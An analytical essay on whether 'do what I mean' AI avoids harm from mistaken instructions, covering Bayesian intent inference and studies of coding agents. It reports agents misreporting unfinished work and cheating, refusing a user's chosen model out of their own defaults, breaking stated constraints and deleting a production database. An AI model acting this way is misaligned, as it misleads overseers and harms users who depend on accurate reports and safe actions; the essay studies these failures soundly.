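# Whether "do what I mean" AI avoids the harm of mistaken instructions

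## The claim, and three kinds of mistaken instruction

"Do what I mean" (DWIM) is a design for AI systems in which the AI acts on what a person meant by an instruction rather than its literal wording. The design is appealing because people word instructions badly and get facts wrong, and a machine that merely obeys acts on each error. The stakes have also risen because people now give AI agents access to inboxes, bank accounts, code repositories and physical infrastructure, as *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) points out.

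Suppose a clinic manager tells an AI agent to delete the duplicate patient records in the archive. If she wrote "archive" but meant the test copy of the database, where staff try out changes, she has made a wording mistake, because her instruction doesn't express what she wants. Wording mistakes can be slips, like this one, or ambiguities or omissions. If she meant what she wrote, but some of the matching records belong to different patients who share a name and date of birth, she has made a factual mistake. Her words express what she intends, but she is wrong about what carrying them out will do. If she wants the old records gone because she thinks nobody needs them, but doctors do, she has a mistaken aim, which is a goal she would drop if she learned the relevant facts.

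A factual mistake and a mistaken aim both rest on a false belief, but they can be told apart by what the person still wants once the belief is corrected. If the manager learns that two of her "duplicates" are different people, she still wants the duplicates gone and only changes the instruction. If she learns that doctors use the old records, she gives up the plan. All three kinds of mistake can cause the same damage, but an agent would need different knowledge to prevent each one. It has to know something about the manager to catch the wording mistake, and about the records to catch the factual mistake. To catch the mistaken aim, it has to know about the doctors and how the manager would react to hearing about them.

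The manager is the agent's principal, the person or body whose instructions the AI is there to serve. Her intention is what she means to bring about by giving the instruction. An AI is corrigible if it accepts correction, new instructions and shutdown from its principal; *Simplifying Corrigibility* reduces the idea to not resisting having one's goals modified. Corrigibility leaves the principal in charge, as intended, but it doesn't make her instructions correct. She can halt the deletion only once she knows that something has gone wrong, and people don't know they are making a mistake while they are making it. A corrigible agent will stop if she notices the wrong folder name after ten seconds, but if the first sign of trouble is a patient with no allergy record, it is too late for stopping to help.

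*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who orders a robot to take an action and a robot that decides whether to comply. It defines the robot's "autonomy advantage" as Δ = E[R(s, a) − R(s, o)], where s is the situation, o is the order, a is what the robot does, R measures how good the result is for the human, and E is the expected value. A robot that always obeys has a = o, so Δ is zero and it does no better or worse than the order. To do better, it must sometimes disobey. To disobey well, the paper proposes a robot that estimates the human's preferences from her orders and acts on the estimate. It presents this as a formal version of an old idea, which it traces to a programmer's tool from around 1970.

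### From typing errors to intentions

Warren Teitelman, who built programming aids for the language Lisp at the firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, created the tool. In his *History of Interlisp* (2008), he recalls his dismay, as a beginner in 1960, at a compiler that reported the word DIMENSION as misspelled but refused to go on, even though it could identify the right word. Years later, he was working at a teletype whose sticking keys doubled his letters. He realized that any competent Lisp programmer looking over his shoulder would have understood what he meant, even without knowing what the program was for, and he thought the computer should be able to do the same. He dates the resulting facility, DWIM, to 1970, while Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual* dates it to 1968. By 1966 he was already using the phrase for a pattern-matching shorthand, a double hyphen that stood for different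 things in different places.

The mechanism was simple. Lisp normally stopped with an error when it reached an undefined name. With DWIM on, it passed the name to a routine that searched a list of words suited to the context, such as functions the user had been working with, and scored each for closeness to the unknown word. The scoring allowed for common typing mistakes, such as a doubled letter or two letters swapped. If a match was very close, DWIM made the correction, printed a notice and carried on. If the match was weaker, it asked the user first. Sometimes it could do neither. *Automatic Error Correction*, the chapter on DWIM in a manual for Interlisp (the later name of Teitelman's system), gives the example of CONZ, which is equally close to the Lisp functions CONS and COND, so the routine could not suggest a correction. Users could also set how freely DWIM made changes. In CAUTIOUS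 mode it asked before altering a program, while in TRUSTING mode it usually went ahead without asking.

According to *Automated programmering* (Teitelman, 1972), all this worked "without any knowledge about the purpose" of the program, but the paper also includes a case where that is not enough. A user tells the system to strip a certain property from every member of a list called ELTS, then realises that he meant a different list, ELEMENTS, and has destroyed valuable data. DWIM does not run, because ELTS is a valid name and Lisp has no error to report. The user recovers the data with a separate command, UNDO. The manager who typed "archive" for "test copy" is in the same position, except that her database may have no UNDO.

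A wrong guess can also do damage. *Automatic Error Correction* assures users that "no harm is done" when DWIM guesses wrong, since they would have had to step in anyway. A footnote adds that this is perhaps not true when the wrong guess starts a destructive computation, though that had not yet happened. The entry *DWIM* in the Jargon File, a collection of programmers' slang and folklore, describes a later accident at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. A programmer typed a command to delete his backup files, whose names all ended in a dollar sign. He had none, so DWIM assumed he meant the same command without the dollar sign, which covered every file on the disk, and began deleting. He stopped it after about half a dozen files. The story may be embellished, but in it DWIM's guess caused all the harm, because the command as typed would have deleted nothing.

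Teitelman closed the 1972 paper with the hope of representing "the intent behind a user request", so that the assistant could take more initiative. Writers on AI now use "do what I mean" for roughly that ambition, which they call intent inference. The AI works out what the user intends, including their purpose, from the instruction, the context and what it knows about people. These writers illustrate the problem with genies rather than Teitelman's bad keyboard. *AIs as Modern Genies* reads the old stories as being about the gap between stated and intended wishes. Tithonus, for example, received immortality but not youth, so he withered and could not die. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a modern genie called the Outcome Pump, a machine that resets time until events score well on a function its user has programmed. It has a regret button, and the function gives a terrible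 score to any future in which the user presses it, so the machine produces a future in which a burning beam falls on the user before they can reach the button.

These are mostly wording mistakes, especially omissions, and they make the remedy look better than it is. The proposed "Genie coefficient" is slanted in a similar way. It measures how far an AI's actions depart from the user's request. On a plain reading of "request", an agent that deletes other patients' records because the manager asked for exactly those records would show no departure.

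The design still has serious backers. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* aims, roughly, for AI systems that follow people's instructions in safe ways. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), Herd expects developers to give the first human-level systems "do what I mean and check" as their central goal.

### Trying to do what someone wants

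Paul Christiano's definition of alignment in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) closely fits the design. An AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Christiano compares the AI to a human assistant who is working as hard as possible for H. Such an assistant can misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it and not realise that H would mind. Alignment in this sense depends on the assistant's motives, so more knowledge would make the assistant better without making it more aligned.

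In Christiano's example, A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Whether A is trying to do what H wants depends on how one reads "what H wants". On the de re reading (Latin for "about the thing"), the phrase refers to what H in fact wants, which is oranges, and A isn't trying to get oranges. On the de dicto reading ("about what is said"), A is trying to do whatever H wants but has a false belief about what that is. Christiano intends the de dicto reading, so A is aligned even when buying apples. He grants that the de re reading is defensible, but he likes it less because it brings in many more problems that he considers less urgent and that probably need different techniques.

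In this sense, the clinic's agent is aligned with the manager if it is trying to do what she wants, even when it takes "archive" to mean the archive and empties it. It is also aligned if it wipes a stranger's file because neither it nor she knew that two patients shared a name. Christiano acknowledges that an aligned AI can err, and he separates getting an AI to try to do the right thing from figuring out which thing is right. Alignment alone therefore can't protect anyone from mistaken instructions. The protection has to come from how well the AI works out what the manager wants, and Christiano considers "what H wants" even murkier than "trying".

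### The claim in premises

The case for DWIM as a safeguard comes to this:

1. When a principal who means no harm gives a harmful command, the command misstates what she wants.
2. The AI can infer what she wants.
3. The AI acts on what it infers and not on the literal command.
4. So the AI avoids the harm.

The words "who means no harm" exclude a manager who orders the deletion to hide malpractice. She is not mistaken in any of the senses above. An agent that read her intention correctly would only help her more effectively, so intent inference would not protect patients from her.

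Even for honest principals, the conclusion needs a small further premise, that the AI knows what its own actions will do. Suppose the agent correctly infers that the manager wants to delete only true duplicates, but shares her mistaken belief that every matching record is a duplicate. It will then delete records she wants to keep, even though it is trying to do what she wants.

Premise 3 assumes that an AI that understands what people mean will be motivated to do it. But an AI could understand what people mean and do something else, because its goals make no reference to what they mean. People easily overlook this possibility when they argue that any AI clever enough to be dangerous will understand what people mean, so telling it to do what they mean solves the problem. Predicting people is useful for almost any goal, so a capable system has reason to become good at it, but serving them is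 useful for far fewer goals. If training had rewarded the clinic agent only for matching the literal text of its orders, it might correctly predict that the manager meant the test copy and still empty the archive.

A developer also cannot simply add the instruction "once you are clever enough to understand our intentions, adopt them". The developer has to install that instruction while the system is still too limited to understand it, and so has to spell it out in criteria the early system can apply. If the criteria are slightly off, the mature system pursues the faulty version, and may know that it is faulty. This argument is based on a programmer writing an AI's goals in code. Developers now train their systems on large amounts of human text and feedback, from which the systems pick up a good deal of ordinary meaning, and this weakens the worry about timing somewhat. But a system can still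 understand an intention without caring about it. The case for DWIM rests on the assumption that the AI does care. That assumption is worth granting, because the main objections apply even to an AI that is sincerely trying to do what its principal wants.

False beliefs are a problem for premise 1. The manager who wants the matching records deleted has asked for exactly what she intends, yet her command is harmful. A defender may answer that she does not really want to delete strangers' files, but that depends on what "wants" means, which is disputed. A different worry applies to premise 2: an AI may misread people in situations unlike those it learned from, which could well include the ones where a mistake would do the most harm.

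With premise 3, the difficulty can arise even when the inference succeeds. An AI might act on the manager's informed preference, meaning what she would want if she knew the relevant facts, and so keep the old records that she told it to delete. It would then be overriding an instruction it had understood because it believed she really wanted something else. She might be grateful later, but if the AI still refuses when she repeats the order, it is no longer corrigible. Until she learns what the doctors know, she also cannot tell a justified override from a misreading.

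## How an AI infers what was meant, and which mistakes that repairs

An AI can act on what its principal wants only if it can work that out from what she says. The standard account of how it might do so uses Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. Applied to instructions, the rule is:

P(intention | instruction) ∝ P(instruction | intention) × P(intention)

P(intention) is the prior, the probability of an intention before the principal has said anything. P(instruction | intention) is the likelihood, the chance that someone with that intention would give that instruction. The AI multiplies the two for each intention it considers, then scales the products to add up to 1, which gives the probability of each intention given the instruction. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

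Take the clinic manager who meant the test copy but typed "archive". Staff clear duplicates out of the test copy all the time and rarely touch the live archive, so the agent starts with a prior of 0.9 for the test copy and 0.1 for the archive. If she means the archive, she will very probably write "archive", so that likelihood is 0.9. If she means the test copy, she would write "archive" only by a slip, and the agent puts the chance of that at 0.05. The products are:

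- Test copy: 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045
- Archive: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

The archive is twice as likely as the test copy, so the test copy has a probability of 1/3. This is an improvement on a literal reader, who would have no doubt, but an agent that acts on the most likely reading will still delete from the archive.

Now suppose the agent finds a message she sent that morning, complaining that duplicates had spoiled a staff training session. If she was ten times more likely to send it when she had the test copy in mind, the odds that she means the test copy rise from 1:2 to 10:2, a probability of 5/6, and the most likely reading is now the right one. The agent can multiply the odds by ten only if the message is separate evidence. If she had written "archive" in the morning too, the same confusion might have caused both messages, and counting it twice would make the agent too sure of the wrong answer.

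### Slips and the people who make them

The result depends heavily on the 0.05, the rate at which she types the wrong name. If she does that one time in a thousand, the test copy's probability drops to about 1%, and the morning's message raises it only to about 9%. If she does it one time in five, the test copy is the more likely reading even without the message, at 2/3.

People seem to keep track of such rates. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) describes a listener who weighs how well each possible message fits the words against how likely this speaker is to mean it. Its fidelity parameter represents how reliably a speaker's words match her message. The paper reviews an experiment in which listeners heard sentences such as "the mother gave the candle the daughter" and often took the speaker to mean that the daughter got the candle. They did this more often when the speaker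 had a strong foreign accent, presumably because they trusted the exact wording less. The accent made no difference when the repair needed two changes to the sentence instead of one. In another experiment, readers who had already seen swapped words from the same source, as in "in the time of nick", were more likely than others to read "the oven cleaned the grandmother" as meaning that the grandmother cleaned the oven.

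So people learn which kinds of errors to expect from each person, as well as how many. Teitelman's DWIM did a crude version of this by allowing for doubled letters, but its spelling scores wouldn't help the manager, because "archive" looks nothing like "test copy". Catching her slip requires knowing what she usually does and what she has been working on. A new assistant would have to guess, but one that has worked with her for a year may know that she mixes up the two names.

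### Ambiguities and the words not chosen

To estimate the likelihoods, an AI needs a model of how people choose their words. The usual model is a noisily rational speaker, who tends to pick the wording that best serves her purpose and errs more often when two wordings are about equally good. A number α sets how strong this tendency is. In *Colors in Context* (2017), for example, the larger α is, the more consistently the speaker picks the most informative wording, after allowing for the effort it takes.

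The best-known model of this kind is the rational speech acts model, which Frank and Goodman published in 2012. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) illustrates it with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker wants to pick out one of these objects and may say only one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". The model builds an interpretation in layers.

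At the bottom is a literal listener, who on hearing "blue" knows only that it fits two objects and gives each a probability of 1/2. Above the literal listener is a speaker who anticipates this and chooses her word by the formula

P(word | object) ∝ exp(α × [ln P_literal(object | word) − cost of the word])

Suppose α is 1 and all words take the same effort to say. If the speaker wants the blue circle, "circle" is certain to succeed and "blue" succeeds half the time, so she says "circle" with probability 2/3 and "blue" with probability 1/3. If she wants the blue square, "blue" and "square" are equally good, so she says each half the time. The pragmatic listener, at the top level, applies Bayes' rule to this speaker. "Blue" has a likelihood of 1/2 if she means the square and 1/3 if she means the circle, so with equal priors the square gets 3/5 and the circle 2/5. *Bayesian Statistical Modeling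 with Predictors from LLMs* (2024) gives the same figures.

Although "blue" fits both objects equally well, the listener leans towards the square because a speaker who wanted the circle had a better word available. Raising α to 4 makes the speaker much more careful and increases the square's probability to about 0.89. People draw inferences like this all the time. If the manager writes that some of the records are duplicates, her staff will assume that not all of them are, because otherwise she would have written "all".

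This makes the model good at ambiguity, but in its basic form it can't repair a slip. The green square gets a probability of zero because the model's speaker never uses a word that is false of the thing she means. If she said "blue" by accident while meaning the green square, the model couldn't infer the right answer with any value of α or any prior. Similarly, a clinic agent with this model would rule out the test copy on reading "archive". To repair slips, the model also has to allow for words that come out wrong however much the speaker cares about being understood, as they did on Teitelman's sticking keys.

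### Omissions and the plan behind the words

When an instruction leaves something out, the AI may have to look beyond the words to find it. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant, CLIPS, that looks for the missing part in the person's plan. They tested it mainly on grid puzzles in which a person wants one of four gems. Locked doors often block the way, and each opens with a key of its own colour. The person takes a few steps and then says something like "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys on the board.

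CLIPS starts by giving every gem the same probability. For each gem it works out a plan for the person and the assistant together, on the assumption that the person is noisily rational in her actions too. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(−βQ), where Q is the estimated cost of reaching the gem that way and β does the job that α did for words. A language model then estimates how likely the person's sentence is as a partial summary of that plan. In outline, the calculation is:

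P(goal | steps, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(steps | goal) × P(words | goal)

The assistant has to ignore its own behaviour when it infers what the person wants. If it treated the fact that it had been standing still as evidence, it could conclude that the person wants something that requires no help.

In one puzzle, the person asks for a single red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS fetches both. In a household simulator, the person lays three plates and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to work out that she wants three of each. Across the 30 gem puzzles, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, against 0.55 when it used only the words and 0.31 when it used only the steps. The 100 people who judged the puzzles averaged 0.67. So a fairly simple model of a person with a plan can match human readers, at least when the person has one of four goals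 and the assistant knows all four. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method of checking every goal breaks down when there are too many. The manager's possible intentions aren't limited to four known options, and applying Bayes' rule to a list of intentions can't identify one that was left off.

When CLIPS remains unsure what a person wants, it picks the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals she might have. If she asks it to unlock a red door and there are two, it opens the one that leads to both of the gems she might want. The same calculation would help the clinic. Say that wrongly deleting from the archive has a cost of 100 and wrongly deleting from the test copy has a cost of 1. Before the agent finds the morning's message, it gives a probability of 1/3 to the test copy and 2/3 to the archive. Deleting from the archive then has an expected cost of about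 33, and deleting from the test copy has an expected cost of about 0.67. The agent should therefore work on the test copy, even though it estimates that she more probably meant the archive. Asking her might be better still, but even without asking, the agent can avoid the worst result of a slip it hasn't managed to correct.

### How language models learn to read intent

Commercial language models learn to interpret requests in training, without developers giving them a table of priors and without needing to write out Bayes' rule. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human text, which includes many requests together with what people did about them. For example, someone asks a colleague for "the file" and gets the one from that morning's meeting, or someone gets a date wrong and the reply uses the right one without comment. To predict such replies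 well, a model needs some grasp of what the first writer wanted.

Developers then train the model on instructions paired with good responses, which is called instruction tuning. Next, in preference training, people compare two responses and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. A response that takes a request absurdly literally usually loses this comparison, so preference training rewards the intended reading even though nobody has defined it.

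Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, tried to find out how much each stage of training contributes. They collected short conversations with two possible replies that mean much the same thing but serve different purposes. For example, a man asked on a Friday whether he is going to the gym might say that he has been slacking and needs to catch up, or he might say, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Each model had to explain what the speaker intended by each reply and why he might choose it over the other. GPT-4.1 then scored the explanation out of ten against a reference that people had checked. The study covered 22 models, including versions of the same model at different stages of training.

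Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters already scored about 6 after pretraining alone, and models that had also had preference training generally scored 8 or more. In direct comparisons, the judge preferred the final version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model to its pretrained version 89% of the time. Instruction tuning alone had less consistent effects, and the largest OLMo-2 model lost to its pretrained version more often than it won after this step. More pretraining text also seemed to help, since a small Qwen-3 model trained on 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) outscored an OLMo-2 model four times its size trained on about 4 trillion.

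These results support the idea that models pick up much of the ability from ordinary text and that later training improves it. However, the AI judge may favour the fluent, tidy explanations that preference training encourages, although its marks agreed fairly well with human raters' marks on a sample. The models were also small by current standards. More importantly, explaining why someone made a joke about the gym is a very different task from choosing the right database. Understanding people also requires inferring their beliefs, because they act on them even when they are false. Qian, Liu and Ji (2026), in *UserHarness*, found that GPT-5.4 averaged 72.61% on five sets of questions about what characters in a story believe, want or will do.

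### The machine that takes everything literally

The behaviour of these models counts against an older fear. Around 2015, many AI safety theorists expected developers to give a general AI one specific goal, perhaps as a mathematical function written in code. They feared the AI would pursue that goal exactly as stated, even where it differed from what the developers wanted. In the popular illustration, someone tells an AI to make as many paperclips as it can, and it does so at the expense of everything else.

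Language models don't usually behave like that. When people give current models loosely worded instructions for ordinary tasks, the models mostly act on the intended meaning, which is what premise 3 requires. Saying only that the models understand English would be a weak reply, since the people who worried about paperclips never doubted that a superintelligence would.

This is a good argument, and it makes the genie stories much less convincing as a description of current AI. It doesn't show that systems trained in other ways, or under much stronger pressure to hit a target, will behave the same way. A claim about what AI "usually" does is also consistent with many failures.

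Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, give some idea of how many. They studied 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents, from September 2024 to April 2026, looking for episodes in which a developer visibly pushed back against what the agent had done. GPT-5.4 searched the logs for these episodes, and a second pass discarded nearly half of them as poorly supported, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% genuine.

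There were 0.132 episodes per developer message in code editors (roughly one for every eight messages) and 0.051 at the command line (roughly one for every twenty). Most messages drew no complaint, which fits the claim that models usually do what people mean. The true failure rate is higher, since developers sometimes fix the code themselves without mentioning it in the conversation.

In 26.95% of the episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. These weren't wild misunderstandings. Typically the developer had left a gap and the agent filled it in a plausible way that turned out to be wrong, for instance by building an infinitely scrolling page for someone who had asked for pagination and wanted numbered pages. Tang and colleagues trace 15.36% of all episodes to an underspecified instruction. (These are shares of the episodes, not of the sessions, and one episode can fall under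 several headings.)

The most common complaint, in 38.33% of episodes, was that the agent had broken a constraint the developer had stated explicitly. One developer asked for a small database change, to allow empty values in one column, and got a full migration procedure. Others told the agent to stop asking for confirmation, or to mark tasks as done only after approval, and had to repeat themselves. In about three-quarters of these cases, the best explanation Tang and colleagues could find was that the agent had failed to follow a clear instruction. Better guesses about intention wouldn't have helped, because the developers had said what they meant.

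In a few cases, guessing may have caused the harm. About 5% of the broken constraints came from agents putting their own defaults ahead of the developer's stated preference. Some refused to use a particular AI model because their outdated knowledge didn't include it. In terms of Bayes' rule, such an agent behaves as if its prior were too strong for the developer's words to change. DWIM made a similar mistake when it "corrected" a harmless command into one that deleted files.

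The consequences were mostly mild. Around 90% of episodes did no more than create extra work for the developer or reduce their trust, and 11 of the 16,118 caused damage that was hard to reverse. But developers were watching, and nearly all the fixes recorded in the logs were made because the developer had objected. The rate of episodes per message fell over the period, although broken constraints made up a growing share of them.

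Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, gives a harsher picture, based mostly on work with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It reports that the models often stopped before finishing a large task, claimed to have finished, and played down what they had left out. Given a small research project that involved reproducing a published paper, Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts without saying so. On very hard tasks, the models quite commonly cheated.

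Yet when he asked a model whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically answered at once that it hadn't, so the instructions were apparently not too hard to understand. He tentatively suggests that training on tasks that are difficult to grade rewards work that looks successful, so models learn to produce such work. If he is right, the account of preference training given above has a flaw. The people who compare responses reward the ones they approve of, and these match what a user meant only as long as those people can distinguish work that succeeds from work that only looks successful.

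This is one researcher's experience, and he says such problems are more common for him because he runs the models for long stretches, with little supervision, on difficult work that is hard to check. He thinks people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming will see fewer of them, and he expected large improvements within a year. Even so, his examples weaken the argument from everyday behaviour where it is most needed. Users who can see the result will notice when the model has missed the point, and training can correct for that, but there is much less evidence that models do what people mean when nobody can easily see the result.

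### Which wording mistakes get repaired

Bayes' rule and developers' experience both suggest that repairing a mistaken instruction depends on whether the missing information is available to the AI. In 2026, two teams tested agents by removing such information.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, took 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or reporting on access logs, and wrote each in seven versions. One version was complete. In the others, either the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), three times on each version, for 20,160 runs in all. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the intended task and kept to the intended constraints, including any it hadn't seen. With complete instructions, 76.5% of runs succeeded. The other versions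 did far worse:

| Part of the request affected | Success when ambiguous | Success when missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Context | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 33.7% | 0.0% |

These figures need careful interpretation because in many cases the agent had little evidence of what the user wanted. One complete task asked for a precise count of the lines in a file. The ambiguous version asked for a suitable summary, and the version with no goal identified the file without saying what to produce. A human assistant could easily misread either version too. When several intentions have similar priors and would all be expressed in the same words, Bayes' rule leaves them about equally likely, so even a perfect reader can only guess.

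Some agents noticed the gap and asked a question, but the experiment gave no replies, so those runs often ended with the task unfinished. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every question had restored the complete instructions, success with a missing goal would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6%, still less than half the rate with complete instructions. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates of the five models when given complete instructions, but the lowest averages when information was missing.

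The most worrying result in the table is the zero for requests that left out a constraint. Agents finished these jobs about 77% of the time, as often as with complete instructions, but broke the unstated rule every time they finished. Some of those rules may have been impossible to guess. A cautious newcomer might have suspected others, such as leaving a protected source of login details alone. With complete instructions, the same agents kept to the rules in 98.7% of runs. That is much better than one might expect from the complaints in real coding sessions, perhaps because each run was a single task with a five-minute limit, while developers need agents to keep following their rules throughout a long conversation.

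Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied more directly the manager's kind of problem, in which an agent may change or delete the wrong thing. They built 69 routine jobs in software operations, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or cleaning out a storage area, many modelled on real accidents. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, 2,208 in total. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared systems. A vague version might refer to "the old one" when several objects fitted. The agents could act without asking for approval, and a program then checked what they had changed.

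In 55.8 to 67.8% of the runs in which agents acted, depending on the agent and model, the agent changed something other than the intended target, did more than the job required, or both. Vague targets caused most of the wrong-target errors. Agents were barely less willing to act when there were signs that a mistake would be serious and hard to undo. This is hard to reconcile with the expected-cost calculation above, in which a modest doubt about the archive was enough to steer the agent away from it. The agents seem to have had trouble working out what people meant, and also to have given too little weight to the stakes when acting on an uncertain guess.

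Ji and colleagues mention an accident similar to the clinic's. In 2026, an agent at PocketOS was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It acted on the live system instead and deleted the company's production database and its backups, which disrupted the car rental businesses that depended on it. The user had intended only the staging environment, but nothing in the instruction enforced that limit.

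Inference repairs ambiguous instructions well when the context favours one reading. CLIPS chose the right way to help almost every time in its puzzles, where the person's movements revealed her goal, and most messages to coding agents lead to no complaint. When the context doesn't favour any reading, agents tend to pick one anyway and are often wrong. Agents can similarly fill in omitted details that a plan or common practice implies, like the number of forks, but they do badly with rules that only the principal knows. This is a serious gap because the rules people leave out are the ones that seem too obvious to mention.

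Slips are harder to assess because the best evidence on them comes from experiments with people. A language model will often work out what was meant by a misspelling or an impossible date, where the literal reading makes no sense. The manager's slip is harder to catch because "archive" is a sensible word for her to have written. An agent can catch it only if it knows her habits or has seen something like the morning's message, and even then it would be wrong one time in six on the figures used here.

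If she has made a factual mistake, the same calculation doesn't protect her, because someone with her intention would write exactly what she wrote. The better the agent is at inference, the more confident it will be that she wants all the matching records gone.

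## Why a correctly read intention can still lead to harm

When the clinic manager makes her factual mistake, she means every match in the archive. She thinks each match is one patient entered twice, but in two cases the records belong to different people.

People base their instructions on what they believe, so someone with a false belief can clearly ask for a harmful act that seems sensible to them. The instruction is good evidence that they intend the act, and an AI that correctly reads this intention and acts on it will do the harm.

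Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.7 that the manager intends to delete every match and 0.3 that she intends something narrower, such as deleting only the matches a clerk has checked. In its first week, the agent knows little about how she writes, and it considers the words "every match" twice as likely if she means every match as if she means something narrower. The odds go from 7:3 to 14:3, or about 82%. A year later, it has learned that she uses words like "every" carefully, and it considers the words 50 times as likely. Starting from the same 7:3, the odds are now 350:3, or about 99%. The agent's doubt in the first week might have been enough to hold it back from a permanent deletion, but after a year it has almost no doubt, and it is right about what she intends.

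A defender of DWIM could reasonably reply that the agent should also have considered the user's purpose. She wants to delete the matches only because she wants the duplicates gone, and an agent that understood this would leave the two odd pairs alone. But the agent would have to infer her purpose and her false belief together, from an instruction that mentions neither.

### Two explanations for the same words

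To do that, the agent has to apply Bayes' rule to combinations of a goal and a belief:

P(goal, belief | instruction) ∝ P(instruction | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief)

The user may want to delete only true duplicates and think every matching record is one, or she may want to delete every match, whoever the records belong to. She would give the same instruction either way. If the probability of her giving it is 0.9 under both explanations, the odds between them stay at their prior value, even if she repeats the instruction ten times.

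The prior helps a lot here, because hardly any clinic managers want to lose the records of real patients. The agent might start with odds of 99:1 for the innocent explanation and end with the same odds. It can be confident about her purpose because language models learn a lot from human text about what people in a given job usually want. But the agent can't tell from that knowledge that her belief is false, so it has to look at the records.

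The order to delete the old records is harder to interpret. The manager may think that nobody uses them, or she may know that a few doctors do and have decided that the storage costs and the privacy risk matter more. Both attitudes are ordinary for a manager, so they might be about equally likely beforehand, and the instruction doesn't make either one more likely. If she thinks nobody uses the records, her aim is mistaken, but if she has already taken the doctors into account, the decision is hers to make and an agent that kept the records would be defying her.

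An agent that knows more than the manager can also misread her by assuming that she knows what it knows. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a person who compares short clips of a robot moving around a grid and wants it to reach some treasure quickly. She wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, near the treasure, so she prefers the clip in which it heads left. If an AI knows that the left side is a dead end and assumes that she knows this too, then under one existing model of such choices it will infer that she highly values something at the left edge. Similarly, an agent that had found the two odd pairs and assumed the manager knew about them would have to conclude that she wanted real patients' records deleted.

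Researchers sometimes assume that a person knows her surroundings perfectly, because this keeps the calculation manageable. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) sets out a joint inference over goals and beliefs, then simplifies it with this assumption, which rules out false beliefs. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) allows for false beliefs by listing possible beliefs and checking each one with every goal and situation. It forms each belief by spreading k equal units of probability over the n situations that fit what the observer first saw, which gives (n + k − 1)! / (k! (n − 1)!) beliefs. That number is manageable for a few boxes that might contain a key. But with ten matching pairs, each of which might or might not be a true duplicate, there are 1,024 situations, and even k = 2 gives 524,800 beliefs.

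### What an AI can learn by watching

A long record of what someone does can sometimes separate their goals from their beliefs, which a single instruction can't do. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and tendency to give in to temptation together. Its subject walks around a small grid of streets looking for lunch. In one case, a noodle shop in the neighbourhood is closed, and he goes to a vegetarian café by a longer route that doesn't pass a doughnut shop. He may be avoiding the doughnuts, or he may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed.

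In the program's results, these possibilities depend on each other. If he firmly believed the noodle shop was open, his route is best explained by a strong liking for noodles. If he didn't believe it was open, the route is equally plausible whatever he thinks of noodles. The program therefore assigns probabilities to several explanations instead of inferring a single preference. Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain this walk and 31 others to explain a similar one. In both cases, people's top three kinds of explanation matched the program's.

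That is a sensible way to handle an ambiguous case, and much better than inferring that he loves vegetarian food. However, the program had a short list of things he could be wrong about, such as whether a shop was open, and it already had the correct answer for each. Apart from the false beliefs and the temptation, it assumed he was noisily rational. Evans and colleagues also judged the program by whether it agreed with human observers. That test is reasonable for lunch but less so for subjects where observers often misjudge people. They stress that a few actions often fail to identify one set of preferences.

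Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, went further and used an inferred false belief to help people. Twelve volunteers played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They played as if gravity were weaker than it was, and they crashed a lot. The system searched for game physics under which their moves would have been nearly the best ones, and it found a version that ran more slowly than the real game. Then, each time a player pressed a key, it worked out where the player expected the craft to go and took the action that would send it there. With this help, players landed successfully far more often, and their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

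This applied DWIM to a factual mistake and worked, which shows that a system can in principle correct for false beliefs. But Reddy and colleagues made the problem easier in several ways. The system had access to the real physics. It assumed that players' beliefs stayed the same and that they chose nearly the best moves given those beliefs. Most importantly, it learned their beliefs from tasks whose goals it already knew. The method can in principle work without known goals, but in practice, not knowing them usually made the right beliefs too hard to find. In a simulation, another program that had to work out goals and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the method that learned beliefs first.

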